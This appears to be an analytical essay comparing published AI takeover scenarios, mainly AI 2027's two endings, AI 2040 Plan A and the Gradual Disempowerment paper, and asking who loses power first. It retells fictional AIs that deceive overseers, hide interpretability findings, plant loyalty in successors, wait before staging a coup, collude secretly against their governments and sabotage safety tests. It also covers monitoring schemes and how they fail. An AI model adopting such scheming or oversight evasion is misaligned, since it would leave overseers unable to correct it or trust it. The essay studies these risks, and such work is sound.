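Critch and Tsimerman (2025) tell a related story in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*. They offer it as a possibility to avoid. Humanoid robots become common from 2027, and some countries later give them legal rights or ban people from owning the most intelligent ones. In 2030, robots join the workforce as legal persons. They pledge their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their original creators and supporters.

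The creators of the robots would lose control and, through the law, their property, but they would keep some income. Only a tiny fraction of humans still matter economically, because they own robots in places that allow it. Solar panels and other infrastructure for machines then replace farmland. Once nobody grows food, the creators' income is of little use, and most people starve within a few years.

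In another of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, robotics companies become self-sufficient, and their employees grow more loyal to the companies than to their countries. Employees who disagree resign. After fighting breaks out between companies and governments, one desperate company releases a lethal pathogen and keeps the vaccine for its employees, hoping to bargain for their safety. The bargaining fails and most of humanity dies. Critch and Tsimerman don't say whether the vaccine works.

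## AI 2027, the race ending: the developer's staff lose their function first and everyone dies together

The companies that make the AI soon drop out of Critch's stories, but *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) keeps one at the centre. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, almost month by month from 2025 until an AI kills nearly everyone in 2030.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He wrote the scenario with the forecaster Eli Lifland, the former AI safety researcher Thomas Larsen, and Romeo Dean, then a student at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. They held about 25 tabletop exercises and got comments from more than 100 people before publishing in April 2025. They invented the company OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real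 one.

AI 2027 splits into two endings in October 2027. In the race ending, which the authors wrote first because they found it most plausible, OpenBrain continues with an AI that its own safety team distrusts. In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down and humans stay in charge.

Christiano wrote in 2019 that in a fast takeoff, the problems he described would occur inside an AI lab rather than across the world. The race ending of AI 2027 describes this in detail, with names, dates and a vote.

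### Inside OpenBrain, up to October 2027

OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind it. To stay ahead, it uses AI mainly to speed up its own research. By January 2027, every researcher is in effect managing a team of AIs. In March the company develops Agent-3, which codes better than any human, and runs 200,000 copies of it. Together, the copies do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. OpenBrain keeps its engineers because people are still better at some things, such as judging which experiments are worth running.

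In *AI 2027*, most of the developer's staff can't usefully contribute by June. Some don't realise this and do harm by micromanaging their AI teams, while others sit and watch the performance scores climb. The best researchers are still very useful, and research would slow by half without the humans. But when these researchers suggest an idea, the AI often replies that it tested the idea three weeks ago and found it unpromising. They work longer and longer hours, in shifts around the clock, because they know their labour will matter for only a few more months.

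Nobody seems to lose their salary at this point. The job losses came earlier, in May, when the government required security clearances. OpenBrain sidelined or fired some foreigners, people with suspect political views, and people sympathetic to AI safety, who it feared might become whistleblowers. It could do without them because AI was already doing so much of the work.

Agent-4 arrives in September and is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed, so roughly a year passes for them every week. The staff can barely follow what the copies are doing. AI 2027 compares the humans' relationship with the AIs to a board's relationship with its company, which would put OpenBrain's actual board two steps away from the work.

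Agent-4 is misaligned. It likes succeeding at tasks and advancing AI, and it sees the company's rules much as a profit-minded chief executive sees regulations. It deceives its overseers and plans to make its successor loyal to itself. The safety team finds worrying but circumstantial evidence of this and asks the company's leaders to shelve Agent-4. The leaders are interested, but DeepCent, a fictional Chinese competitor, is only two months behind.

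Then someone leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. The public is furious, and Congress issues subpoenas. The White House, also worried about how powerful OpenBrain has become, sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The White House considers replacing the chief executive with someone it trusts, but backs off after intense protests by employees. Most of those employees have been useless as researchers for four months, but they can still influence who runs the company.

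The chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests a compromise that lets OpenBrain continue at almost full speed. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

### The race ending, date by date

| Date | OpenBrain's staff | Its leaders and owners | Other workers | Citizens and governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | Most can no longer contribute | Leaders start to take strategic advice from AI | Most still have their jobs, though junior programmers are struggling | Only a small circle of officials knows how capable the AI is |
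| July 2027 | A cheaper AI outperforms the typical employee | The company releases that AI to the public, and investors pour billions into AI start-ups | Hiring of new programmers nearly stops | 60% of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain |
| October 2027 | The safety team loses the argument | Leaders now share decisions with officials on the Oversight Committee, which votes 6–4 to continue | AI does 25% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, and unemployment is up one point in a year | The public learns of the danger, and the White House considers replacing the chief executive |
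| December 2027 | No further change | Probably the last month of plausible human control | The economy is booming | The same last chance, though few people realise it |
| Mid-2028 | No further change | Leaders accept almost everything the AI recommends, and the company's value soars | Many lose their jobs, with generous support | Tax revenue grows as fast as the economy |
| 2029 | Obsolete, like everyone else | Leaders act out their jobs, and early investors are trillionaires | They act out their jobs or live on a luxurious basic income | The US and China sign a peace deal that their AIs proposed |
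| Mid-2030 | Nearly all die | Nearly all die | Nearly all die | Nearly all die |

Most of the staff lose their function six months before the last month in which humans could plausibly keep control. Widespread job losses come about a year after the staff lose their function, when it is already too late to do anything about the AI, and everyone dies two years after the job losses.

The 6–4 vote shows that the committee still has effective control in October. If two of the six had voted the other way, OpenBrain would have slowed down, which is enough to keep humans in charge in the scenario's other ending. Agent-4 then builds Agent-5, which is loyal to Agent-4 and better at office politics than any group of humans. The committee gives Agent-5 more and more autonomy. China's leader, frightened of misaligned AI, offers large concessions in exchange for a pause, but OpenBrain's leaders persuade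 the President to refuse on the grounds that they are winning.

### Two and a half years at the top

From December 2027 to mid-2030, OpenBrain's leaders are rich and still in office but powerless. This period is longer than the year or so in Christiano's scenario and much shorter than the decade in Critch's.

The leaders probably don't notice. To them, Agent-5 is the best employee they have ever had, and almost everyone with access talks to it for hours a day. Losing it would feel like working without a laptop and being abandoned by a best friend. Even officials who are suspicious of it have little choice but to use it, because those who refuse lose out to rivals who don't.

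They also keep their formal authority. In 2028 Agent-5 still needs permission for important decisions, and in 2030 its successor asks before it builds factories over the places where people live. People say yes because they trust its advice and so many of them are making money. By 2029 everyone knows that the AIs could overpower humanity, but every week without a disaster makes people more confident that the AIs don't want to.

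Owners do even better on paper. OpenBrain is worth about $1 trillion in early 2026, and by mid-2028 its valuation is so high that people joke about it. The trillionaires of 2029 seem to be early investors in the special economic zones, where AI runs the factories and governments waive most of the rules. AI 2027 doesn't say how much OpenBrain's founders and shareholders are worth, but presumably many of them own stakes in both the company and the zones.

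Many workers outside OpenBrain lose their jobs in 2028. Some move to the special economic zones, where Agent-5 offers huge salaries and company shares to people who will build factories, and directs every detail of their work through phones and smart glasses. Until there are enough robots to take over this work, a displaced office worker who builds factories is more useful to the AI than OpenBrain's best researcher.

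Disease and poverty mostly disappear, and governments treat people who lose their jobs generously. Nearly everyone experiences relative disempowerment, but almost nobody experiences absolute disempowerment until the AI kills them. In mid-2030 it decides that the remaining humans are in the way and kills most of them within hours. Machines then find the few survivors, including people in bunkers and on submarines, so an owner with an expensive bunker would gain very little time.

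In the epilogue, the AI breeds human-like creatures that sit in something like offices, read reports on its progress and enthusiastically approve of everything. Their job is roughly the one OpenBrain's staff had in the summer of 2027. The arrangement satisfies some of the drives the AI picked up in training.

### Why the people closest to the AI lose control first

OpenBrain automates its own research before anyone else's work, so its researchers are the first people whose work AI takes over completely. The company also keeps its best models to itself for months, so in August 2027 a nurse or an accountant can use only the cheaper version of Agent-3, while OpenBrain relies on far more capable systems.

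Humans need several days to double-check what Agent-3 does in one, so OpenBrain uses older AIs to watch newer ones. This works less well as the capability gap between them grows. The AI's advice on short-term decisions keeps proving good, and the leaders become less sceptical of it. By September, Agent-4 has significant control over the company's daily operations and handles its cybersecurity. Unemployment is still within its normal range, so the economic news gives no reason to suspect any of this.

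The public knows part of what is happening by late 2026, when 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington, mostly over jobs. A leak in October 2027 reveals the rest while there is still time to stop. But a committee of ten decides whether to stop, and the public has no vote. America's allies have even less influence, because they have seen only obsolete models.

In July, OpenBrain's American rivals see the danger to their own position and push for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down. They are too late, because OpenBrain already has the President's support. The race ending doesn't cover the rivals after that, so it offers little evidence of what happens to the staff and owners of a second-place developer.

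### Why the AI waits

Agent-4 stays inside its developer, whereas the AI in older takeover stories often escapes as soon as it can. Lifland explained why in AXRP's *50* (2026), an interview with the podcast's host, Daniel Filan. Leading companies control most of the world's AI chips, so an escaped AI would have too little computing power to keep up with the ones still inside, and people might catch it. If it stays and seems trustworthy, the company and then the government will start using it to make strategic decisions, which lets it take over each in turn without escaping.

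The developer's leaders are valuable to the AI for a while because they have influence with the President, control of the computers and the authority to sign documents. An AI that wanted all three would have good reason to keep them happy and in their jobs.

Filan pointed out that the argument is weaker if several companies are roughly tied for the lead, because an AI that captured one of them would have the trust of only part of the government. Lifland expected one company to pull ahead as AI became more capable, though he wasn't sure.

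The second delay is between the AI gaining control and killing people. In December 2027 Agent-5 could plausibly attempt an open coup, but people could probably still shut it down, and they have nuclear weapons and a lead in the physical world. If it waits a few years, the AI loses only a tiny fraction of the resources it aims to collect in space, whereas if a coup fails it could lose everything. So it spends 2028 and 2029 building robots, power plants and chip factories until it can survive without people.

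When Filan asked on AXRP why something so capable would need two years, Lifland said the authors didn't feel strongly about the number and hadn't thought much about the exact timing. They were more confident that the point of no return came in late 2027. The leaders' long period of comfort therefore depends on one of the scenario's less certain estimates. If robots were quicker to build, the leaders might get only a few months.

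Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans at less than 50%, though he said many of the scenario's authors were close to 50% when they wrote it. Keeping people alive would slow the AI's building work only slightly, so even a very faint concern for them might be enough for the AI to spare them. One proposal he mentioned is to move everyone to Antarctica. OpenBrain's owners would then survive, but their shares would probably be of little use to them.

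### The authors' own grades and new dates

The 2027 in the title was the year the authors thought most likely, though their medians were later. Some readers took it as a firm prediction. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading the scenario as what would happen if things went faster than in about 80% of cases. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that helped write the timeline supplement, gave an early date less probability than the main authors did.

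Their forecasts then moved later. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's forecast was "around 2030", and the group's new model put superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked the scenario's first year and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Most of the descriptive predictions were on track. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. At 65% speed, the climb from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes a year in the scenario, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would delay the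 climb by roughly another year.

The forecasts then moved earlier again. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the group's timelines slightly.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic so much that it was five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, the chance of this had been less than 4% under even their most aggressive model. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%.

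The group defines the automated coding milestone as the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. A superhuman AI researcher is roughly one that a company would choose over the world's best human research team if it could have only one of them. The second definition leaves some room for human researchers, since a company might still do best with both. But if the forecast is right, OpenBrain's real counterparts could reach the stage the scenario describes for June 2027 at about that time.

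Lifland and colleagues take their main evidence from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports the conclusion. Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

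Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees with the direction of the change, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default.

None of this tests the order of losses. The grades cover 2025, when nobody at OpenBrain had lost anything, and the revised forecasts predict AI capabilities. Neither shows whether a committee would vote to continue, or whether its members would still have any influence a year later.

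### Is it too fast?

Critics most often object to the scenario's speed. Gary Marcus, a retired New York University neuroscience professor and longstanding critic of AI forecasts, called the story "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, told The Independent that he disagreed with the timeline but thought the project had started useful discussions about risk.

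Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* relays Malcolm Murray's doubts from *The Guardian*. Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, argued that AI would need many more practical skills that work in a messy world before anything like AI 2027 could happen. He expects the world's enormous inertia to delay a complete transformation of society.

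Murray said this in January 2026, before the evidence that led the authors to bring their dates forward appeared. But that evidence is about research inside one AI company, and his argument is mostly about everywhere else. Hospitals, courts and building sites could be slow to change even if AI research were almost fully automated next year.

If he is right about that, the gap between OpenBrain's staff losing their function and most other workers losing theirs would probably be longer than the scenario's one year or so, and might be several years. Inertia gives OpenBrain's researchers very little protection, and the nurse much more, because the researchers work on computers in a company that badly wants to automate them.

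The leaders' position is harder to predict. If factories and robots developed more slowly, the AI would need people for longer, and the leaders would have more years of wealth without power. But voters, soldiers and foreign governments would also have longer to work out what had happened and try to reverse it. In the scenario, the public hates OpenBrain by July 2027 and is content with the AI economy a year later, which is a very quick change. The generous payments help explain it, but Jedlička's complaint that such stories leave out organised opposition applies here too.

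AI 2027 estimates that the progress it describes through 2027, from an AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to one that beats everyone at everything, could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. Scaled in proportion, the six months between the staff losing their function and everyone losing control could be anything from about five weeks to two and a half years. The shortest gap would hardly give the researchers time to realise they were useless, while the longest could include a presidential election.

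## AI 2027, the slowdown ending: a few executives and officials end up in charge

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain's Oversight Committee votes 6–4 to stop and reassess, because the public is furious and some members are afraid of Agent-4. Humanity survives, and the AIs obey a committee of 10 to 20 people. The AI Futures Project labels this outcome "OpenBrain Committee Takeover" in its summary.

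### Outside researchers catch Agent-4

Before shutting Agent-4 down, OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that half a million copies had used to exchange thoughts, so they have to write to one another in English on Slack. Weaker AIs can read all of Slack, and the safety team uses them to look for lies.

OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which roughly quintuples its expertise, since only about ten people inside its secure project had much experience with alignment. The researchers take frozen copies of Agent-4 from different weeks, isolate them and ask each one about its past work. Every copy claims that the work is too complicated for humans to understand, but the copies can no longer agree on a story, and they contradict one another when the researchers ask follow-up questions. Agent-4 had mostly worked out how to read an AI's internal workings, and it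 was hiding this so that it could make its successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down.

Agent-4's replacement, Safer-1, has to reason in plain English. It is still misaligned, but people can read its plans, so they could catch a plot early. It speeds up AI research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. By January 2028, hundreds more alignment researchers have joined and helped produce Safer-2, which is aligned and still reasons in a form people can read.

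In AI 2027's slowdown ending, some human researchers become useful again because OpenBrain no longer fully trusts its AIs. The AIs still do all of the coding and most of the thinking, but the company needs people to read the experiment reports and argue about them. This lasts until April 2028, when OpenBrain develops Safer-4, which is far smarter than any human. By then, the alignment experts have remained useful for about ten months longer than most of the company's researchers. Some people beg for more time but don't get it. AIs tutor the technical staff, who fall further behind even as they learn.

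### Five companies pay for the delay

OpenBrain loses its lead by slowing down, and by December 2027 DeepCent's AI is about as good as OpenBrain's. But OpenBrain has far more computing power, most of it from its American rivals.

In November the President uses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. He effectively closes the frontier AI projects of the five trailing US companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, about five times DeepCent's.

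The five companies' leaders agree not to sue over this and accept token payments for computers that could have fetched an enormous price. In return, they and many of their staff join OpenBrain, where chief executives now share power with government officials. The leaders make this deal because they want to keep some power and have less faith in OpenBrain's safety record than OpenBrain does.

The deal is much worse for their shareholders, whom the scenario doesn't discuss. The leaders give away something that largely belongs to the shareholders and get positions for themselves. Real shareholders might well sue even if their chief executives didn't. Employees who don't move to OpenBrain would presumably lose their jobs in late 2027, some months before job losses speed up elsewhere.

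Leaders who have thought less about superintelligence accept titles that will hardly matter in a few months, when the AIs are smarter. OpenBrain's leaders have won the American race but now have to share control with the rivals they beat.

### Why nobody seizes power

OpenBrain's AIs follow the Spec, a document that sets out their goals and rules. It is vague about whose orders come first, but seems to put the company's leaders at the top. The people in the new structure increasingly understand what this means, and a few fantasise about taking over the world.

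A small group of executives and security staff could secretly rewrite the Spec to make the AIs loyal to them. The AIs would still appear to obey the company and the government while everyone came to depend on them. The plotters could think they were justified. An executive could reason that the President would otherwise demand the AIs' personal loyalty, and the President could reason that nobody elected the executive.

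Nobody goes through with building secret loyalties into the AIs. Conscience stops some of them. Others worry that their allies will lose their nerve or that the AIs will betray them, and they would rather not deceive the alignment team trying to save their lives. Secret loyalties are also harder to hide in an AI that reasons in English, since researchers looking for the AI's own hidden goals would probably find the loyalties too. The most ambitious decide to wait for a better opportunity.

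The Oversight Committee then expands to five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. Six companies have now merged, so if there were only five seats for executives, at least one company would have none. The committee adopts several rules:

- The full committee must approve any change to the Spec.
- Orders that the committee formally approves outrank orders from individual project leaders.
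- The AIs must not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs.
- All members, along with their staff and AI assistants, can read the logs of everyone's conversations with the most powerful models.

The last rule stops a member from secretly asking a superintelligence how to get rid of the others. These rules all protect the members from one another but give no one outside the committee a say.

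### Workers, voters and tycoons

Job losses speed up in early 2028, and by May both parties are promising a basic income to anyone who loses their job. By October, copies of Safer-4 inside the government are managing the change so well that people are happy to be replaced. Over the next few years poverty disappears even in developing countries, though some things stay scarce, such as Manhattan penthouses, which become even harder for most people to afford.

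Citizens keep their elections, partly by luck. The committee controls Safer-3, which could be the best campaign adviser in the world, but the members don't all support the same candidate for president in 2028, and the shared logs prevent anyone from secretly getting its help. Some members also have principles, and there is an implicit threat that someone will talk to the press. The committee agrees to give both major parties the same access to Safer-3.

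At town halls, voters ask who controls the AIs. The Vice President, who is running for president, alludes to a group of experts and technocrats. His opponent wants Congress in charge. The Vice President replies that Congress would be too slow, and he wins the election easily.

The election is fair because the committee chooses to keep it fair. The committee also influences the public less visibly. OpenBrain's net approval is around −20% in March, and in May the company releases a small version of Safer-4 with secret instructions to improve how people feel about AI.

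OpenBrain's shareholders become very rich. The company is worth $10 trillion by February 2028, and a fraction of a percent of its shares would buy the car factories it wants to convert to robot production. By 2029, people with the right AI investments are billionaires or trillionaires. Yet they are disempowered relative to the "tiny circle of people who actually control the AIs", whom Kokotajlo and colleagues rank above even the richest tycoon. The tycoons' wealth also depends on that circle, because the government will soon get almost all its revenue from taxing AI companies, or perhaps from nationalising them.

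The committee may have less control than it thinks. By February 2028, OpenBrain's chief executive consults Safer-3 on most decisions. AIs wrote most of the safety case for Safer-4, and if it is wrong, nobody will know until it is too late. A committee member would see much the same things in both endings: excellent advice from an AI, a booming economy and a peace deal with China that AIs negotiated. Safer-4 is honest in this ending, but the member has no independent way to check.

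### China's leaders send a negotiator that works for itself

DeepCent's leaders know about Agent-4 and suspect that their own AI has the same problem. But they can't slow down without falling further behind, and they have even less alignment expertise than OpenBrain had before the outside researchers came. The Communist Party succumbs to wishful thinking and orders DeepCent to use a quick method, which fails even though everyone in the room thought it would work.

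By June 2028, the resulting AI, DeepCent-2, is advising the government and is part of the armed forces. American diplomats warn that it is probably misaligned and offer tests that Safer-4 has designed. The Chinese run the tests and find nothing wrong. The Americans suggest that DeepCent-2 may have sabotaged the tests, and ask how long it has been in charge of security at China's data centres.

DeepCent-2 wants to do research and gather resources forever, and it regards the Chinese population as a nuisance. In July, it secretly offers Safer-4 a deal. The two AIs agree that Safer-4 will get most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 the rest. For a few percent more of those resources, DeepCent-2 will also let the United States overthrow the Chinese government. Safer-4 reports all of this to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about a generous peace treaty. Both countries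 then replace their chips with new ones that can only run a jointly designed AI, which secretly enforces the real agreement.

Around 2030, protests for democracy spread across China, and the state's own AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them. Drones help carry out a bloodless coup, and elections follow. Other countries go through similar changes and join a world government that is called the United Nations but is obviously under American control.

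China's leaders have therefore lost effective control by mid-2028, about two years before they lose their offices. The scenario doesn't describe what happens to DeepCent's staff and executives. Their AI gets part of space, but nothing suggests that they get any of it. Ordinary Chinese people get elections, and perhaps the same prosperity as everyone else, so they may be better off than their former rulers.

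The losing American developers do far better than the losing Chinese one, DeepCent. The President needs the American chief executives' cooperation, and they can trade it for positions in the new structure. China's leaders also have plenty to bargain with, including the threat of war, but DeepCent's AI negotiates for them and doesn't care what happens to them. OpenBrain could stop and fix its AI because it could buy five rivals' computers, but DeepCent was behind in the race and had no such reserve, so it couldn't do the same.

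### How long the committee can last

In an appendix on who rules the future, Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that this arrangement can't last. AI now costs little to use, so people will eventually use it to find out who really runs their country, and they will want that power back. The committee must then give up control of the AIs or use them to end democracy.

The committee might give up control if some members want power to be widely shared. Those members could go to the press or to Congress. Congress could do little against a united committee with every AI on its side, but if the committee is split, neither faction can use the AIs against the other, and Congress can influence the result. Control might then pass to Congress and eventually to the public.

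Other members might be ambitious enough to fight for power, or might want to hide things they did on their way up from a superintelligent investigator. Safer-4's successors could offer them a plan with very little risk of failure. The plan might not even require violence, only manipulating the public into wanting whatever the committee wants. The committee could placate members who objected with concessions, or remove them.

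According to the appendix, this struggle will mostly happen in 2028, and by 2030 each member will probably know whether their position is secure. An executive on the committee in November 2027 could therefore be one of the most powerful people in history that winter and have lost that power a year later, though they would still be rich.

According to the appendix, the committee would be subverting democracy if it permanently restricted people to AIs that hide how powerful the committee is. The secret instructions in the public version of Safer-4 are a step in that direction, as are the AI advisers that people carry on their phones in 2029, which try to be honest "except on certain topics".

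Kokotajlo and his co-authors don't recommend this ending. They wrote it by asking what would most likely keep humans in control after the events of October 2027, and they consider its assumptions about alignment optimistic. They think slowing down is better than racing, but they reject many of the story's other choices. They describe the ending as muddling through with luck and "virtuous people winning power struggles". In 2025, they thought OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be aiming for something like it.

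### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a scenario it does recommend, *AI 2040: Plan A*. In it, the United States and China agree to slow down together and verify each other's compliance, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

Kokotajlo explains its four principles in a podcast episode by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Governments ban the runaway automation of AI research, companies publish how they train their models, other companies and countries get a chance to catch up, and the progress is reversible if the deal collapses. The first principle is mainly meant to prevent loss of control, and the second and third to prevent anything like the Oversight Committee.

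The AI companies survive in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by AI 2027 co-author Scott Alexander. Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek are among those that continue to train and sell AI, working in monitored data centres under a limit on capabilities that both governments raise at the same time. Each country regulates its own companies.

A supplement, *AI 2040 transparency plan*, has AI developers publish nearly all of their research. They withhold only the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI), much of the training data and a few other sensitive details. Anyone can buy computing time in the research data centres and get the same access to new models as the company's own researchers. If an executive tried to give an AI a secret loyalty, people could find a public record of it.

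Under this plan the five trailing companies would catch up instead of closing. The leader would lose its main advantage, knowing how to build better AI than anyone else. Kokotajlo expects AI to become a commodity, with many similar products competing for customers. Owners of a leading developer would still have a valuable company in a fast-growing economy, but a much smaller share of the industry than if they had won the race. They would also face an unusual risk, because if the deal broke down, the two governments would destroy the data centres built since it began.

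Staff at AI companies might keep useful work for longer. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the world would be much better off if AI companies automated their own jobs last, but that they are automating them first. A ban on runaway automation should delay the loss of those jobs, although large-scale AI research stops for about six months in 2029. Any delay is temporary, since AI matches the best human experts by the mid-2030s, and only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37. Everyone receives a citizens' dividend, which according to Astral Codex Ten starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for extreme deflation.

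Plan A also has humans give up some control on purpose. Around 2040, once researchers are very confident that the AIs are aligned, governments give the AIs the final say over things like nuclear weapons. Human leaders still make everyday policy, but the AIs will refuse to help any leader who attempts a coup. No executive or official ends up with the power that the Oversight Committee had.

### Would the people in charge agree to it?

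*AI 2040 transparency plan* predicts that the leading AI companies and large parts of the US government will probably oppose publishing so much research. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, also predicts that the leading companies will resent losing market share, but that this will matter less as AI becomes a bigger political issue.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why a frightened government wouldn't just take over the companies, since they are so unpopular and the Defense Production Act already exists. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, the President does something close to that, so its writers evidently find it believable. A takeover would leave the companies' owners much worse off than Plan A would.

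Another critic worries more about the governments. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the plan has detailed ways to catch cheating but no procedure for settling disputes, which leaves the two presidents to bargain and threaten each other. It also objects that the monitoring would let governments read most of what people do with AI. One of Plan A's authors replied that the group had tried hard to reduce concentration of power, and thought surveillance would be even worse under its other scenarios, except for one that halts nearly all AI research. A commenter then argued that only such a halt could prevent concentration of power. The commenter thought any other plan for spreading power could be changed slightly to leave power with the people carrying it out, and that they would always prefer that version.

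The commenter's objection assumes that the people carrying out the plan can agree on how to cheat everyone else. The Oversight Committee keeps the 2028 election fair partly because its members can't agree on a candidate, and the United States and China would trust each other even less. But the two governments might not need much trust to agree to spy on their own citizens, since neither would lose by it.

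The authors give something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of catastrophe even if it does.

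## The gradual disempowerment paper: workers and citizens first, institutions' own leaders later

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud published *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025, three months before AI 2027. The paper covers the economy, culture and the state in turn, and treats AI developers mostly as companies like any other. Unlike AI 2027, it doesn't tell a story or feature a fictional developer like OpenBrain. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, condensed the argument for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, that July.

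The paper's scenario does not depend on most of what drives the others. AI improves step by step, without a sudden jump, and no AI has to seek power, deceive anyone or disobey an instruction. Kulveit and colleagues still think people could lose control for good, and that this could end in extinction.

### Why institutions serve people at all

According to "Gradual Disempowerment", economies and governments give people roughly what they want partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions can't run without them. A government that wants tax revenue and a strong army has a reason to keep its people healthy and educated, whatever its leaders think of them. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

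Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who used to lead a team at Anthropic, put the point more bluntly in an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He said Western states have treated people well for the last 200 or 300 years because they needed them, and because freedom and private property turned out to be the best way to achieve growth.

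Conditions can still get very bad in a country that needs its people's labour. Duvenaud mentions North Korea as a country whose people have almost no say, yet North Korea also needs workers and soldiers. The need for human labour therefore gives people only a little protection, and the paper warns that AI could remove even that.

AI would also follow existing bad incentives more effectively. Duvenaud's example is clickbait. Viewers regret watching it, and the people who make it know it is bad, but anyone who makes something better loses viewers. If every producer had a perfectly obedient AI, there would presumably be more clickbait, and it would be harder to resist.

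### The economy

Workers receive about 60% of US output as pay. That pay funds much of consumer spending, which makes up about 70% of output, and companies make things that people want largely because of this spending. A company that replaces its staff with AI spends their wages on chips and electricity instead, and the firms that supply those may have replaced their staff too.

Wages might rise for a while before they collapse, as in a graph in the January paper. This can happen because cheap machine work makes people more productive as long as some tasks still need a person. For example, an architect who can get drawings made for free can take on more clients. Once machines can also deal with the clients, the architect is competing with something that gets cheaper every year. Wages could therefore be highest shortly before the collapse, which would make wage statistics a poor warning.

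Economists often reply that people will always be able to find work at some wage, because even if machines are better at everything, there is still a gain from leaving some tasks to people. Duvenaud accepts this in principle, but thinks the trouble of employing people would outweigh the gain, just as few firms would want to hire a 12-year-old even for a dollar an hour. Using a human surgeon would come to look irresponsible if a machine were safer. Investors would also see less reason to pay for universities, which would leave the next generation of workers further behind.

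During the relative stage, most people might be very comfortable. Goods and services become cheap, and Duvenaud imagines a possibly long period in which people enjoy luxury apartments while the machine economy grows around them. The absolute stage begins when that economy has doubled so many times that a basic resource runs short. He suggests land or power, but doesn't have a strong view on what it would be.

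His example is a family living happily on an acre of land. The rest of society starts to see this as decadent, because the same energy could run millions of digital minds that seem more deserving. A tax on the acre could push the family out without anyone confiscating the land, just as property taxes already push some older people out of houses that are bigger than they need.

Wiblin objected that the Earth is tiny compared with the resources in space, so AI systems would lose almost nothing by leaving it to humans. Duvenaud answered that this depends on whether anyone can promise to leave the Earth to humans and enforce that promise. He compared people to a monkey in a jungle beside a growing city. A single city government might decide to protect the jungle, but without one, some neighbor of the monkey will always want a little more land.

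### Culture

Kulveit was the author who pushed for including culture. Groups whose beliefs harm them badly enough have tended to die out or adopt better ones. Duvenaud mentions the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he says rejected both violence and sex, and that no longer exists. He thinks this pressure has already weakened because people are richer and increasingly share one global culture.

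AI weakens it further by making culture that machines can pass on to one another, so an idea could spread widely without doing people any good. In the relative stage, people may have more music, stories and company than ever, but less influence over which ideas catch on. In the absolute stage, the culture becomes hostile to them. Duvenaud suggests that asking for a large share of the economy for humans might come to count as prejudice, and could even become illegal in practice.

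This is the least developed part of the argument, and Wiblin told Duvenaud that people were still working out what it would look like. Duvenaud compares control over how ChatGPT frames a controversial subject to the old fights over Wikipedia. The chatbot company's leaders would gain cultural influence while most other people lost it, at least until the models learned more from one another than from the company.

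### The state

States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. The paper uses rentier states to show what happens when one of these needs disappears. These states get most of their revenue from oil or other natural resources, so their governments depend less on taxing citizens and have less reason to listen to them. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would be in a similar position, and it could also use AI to replace its officials and soldiers.

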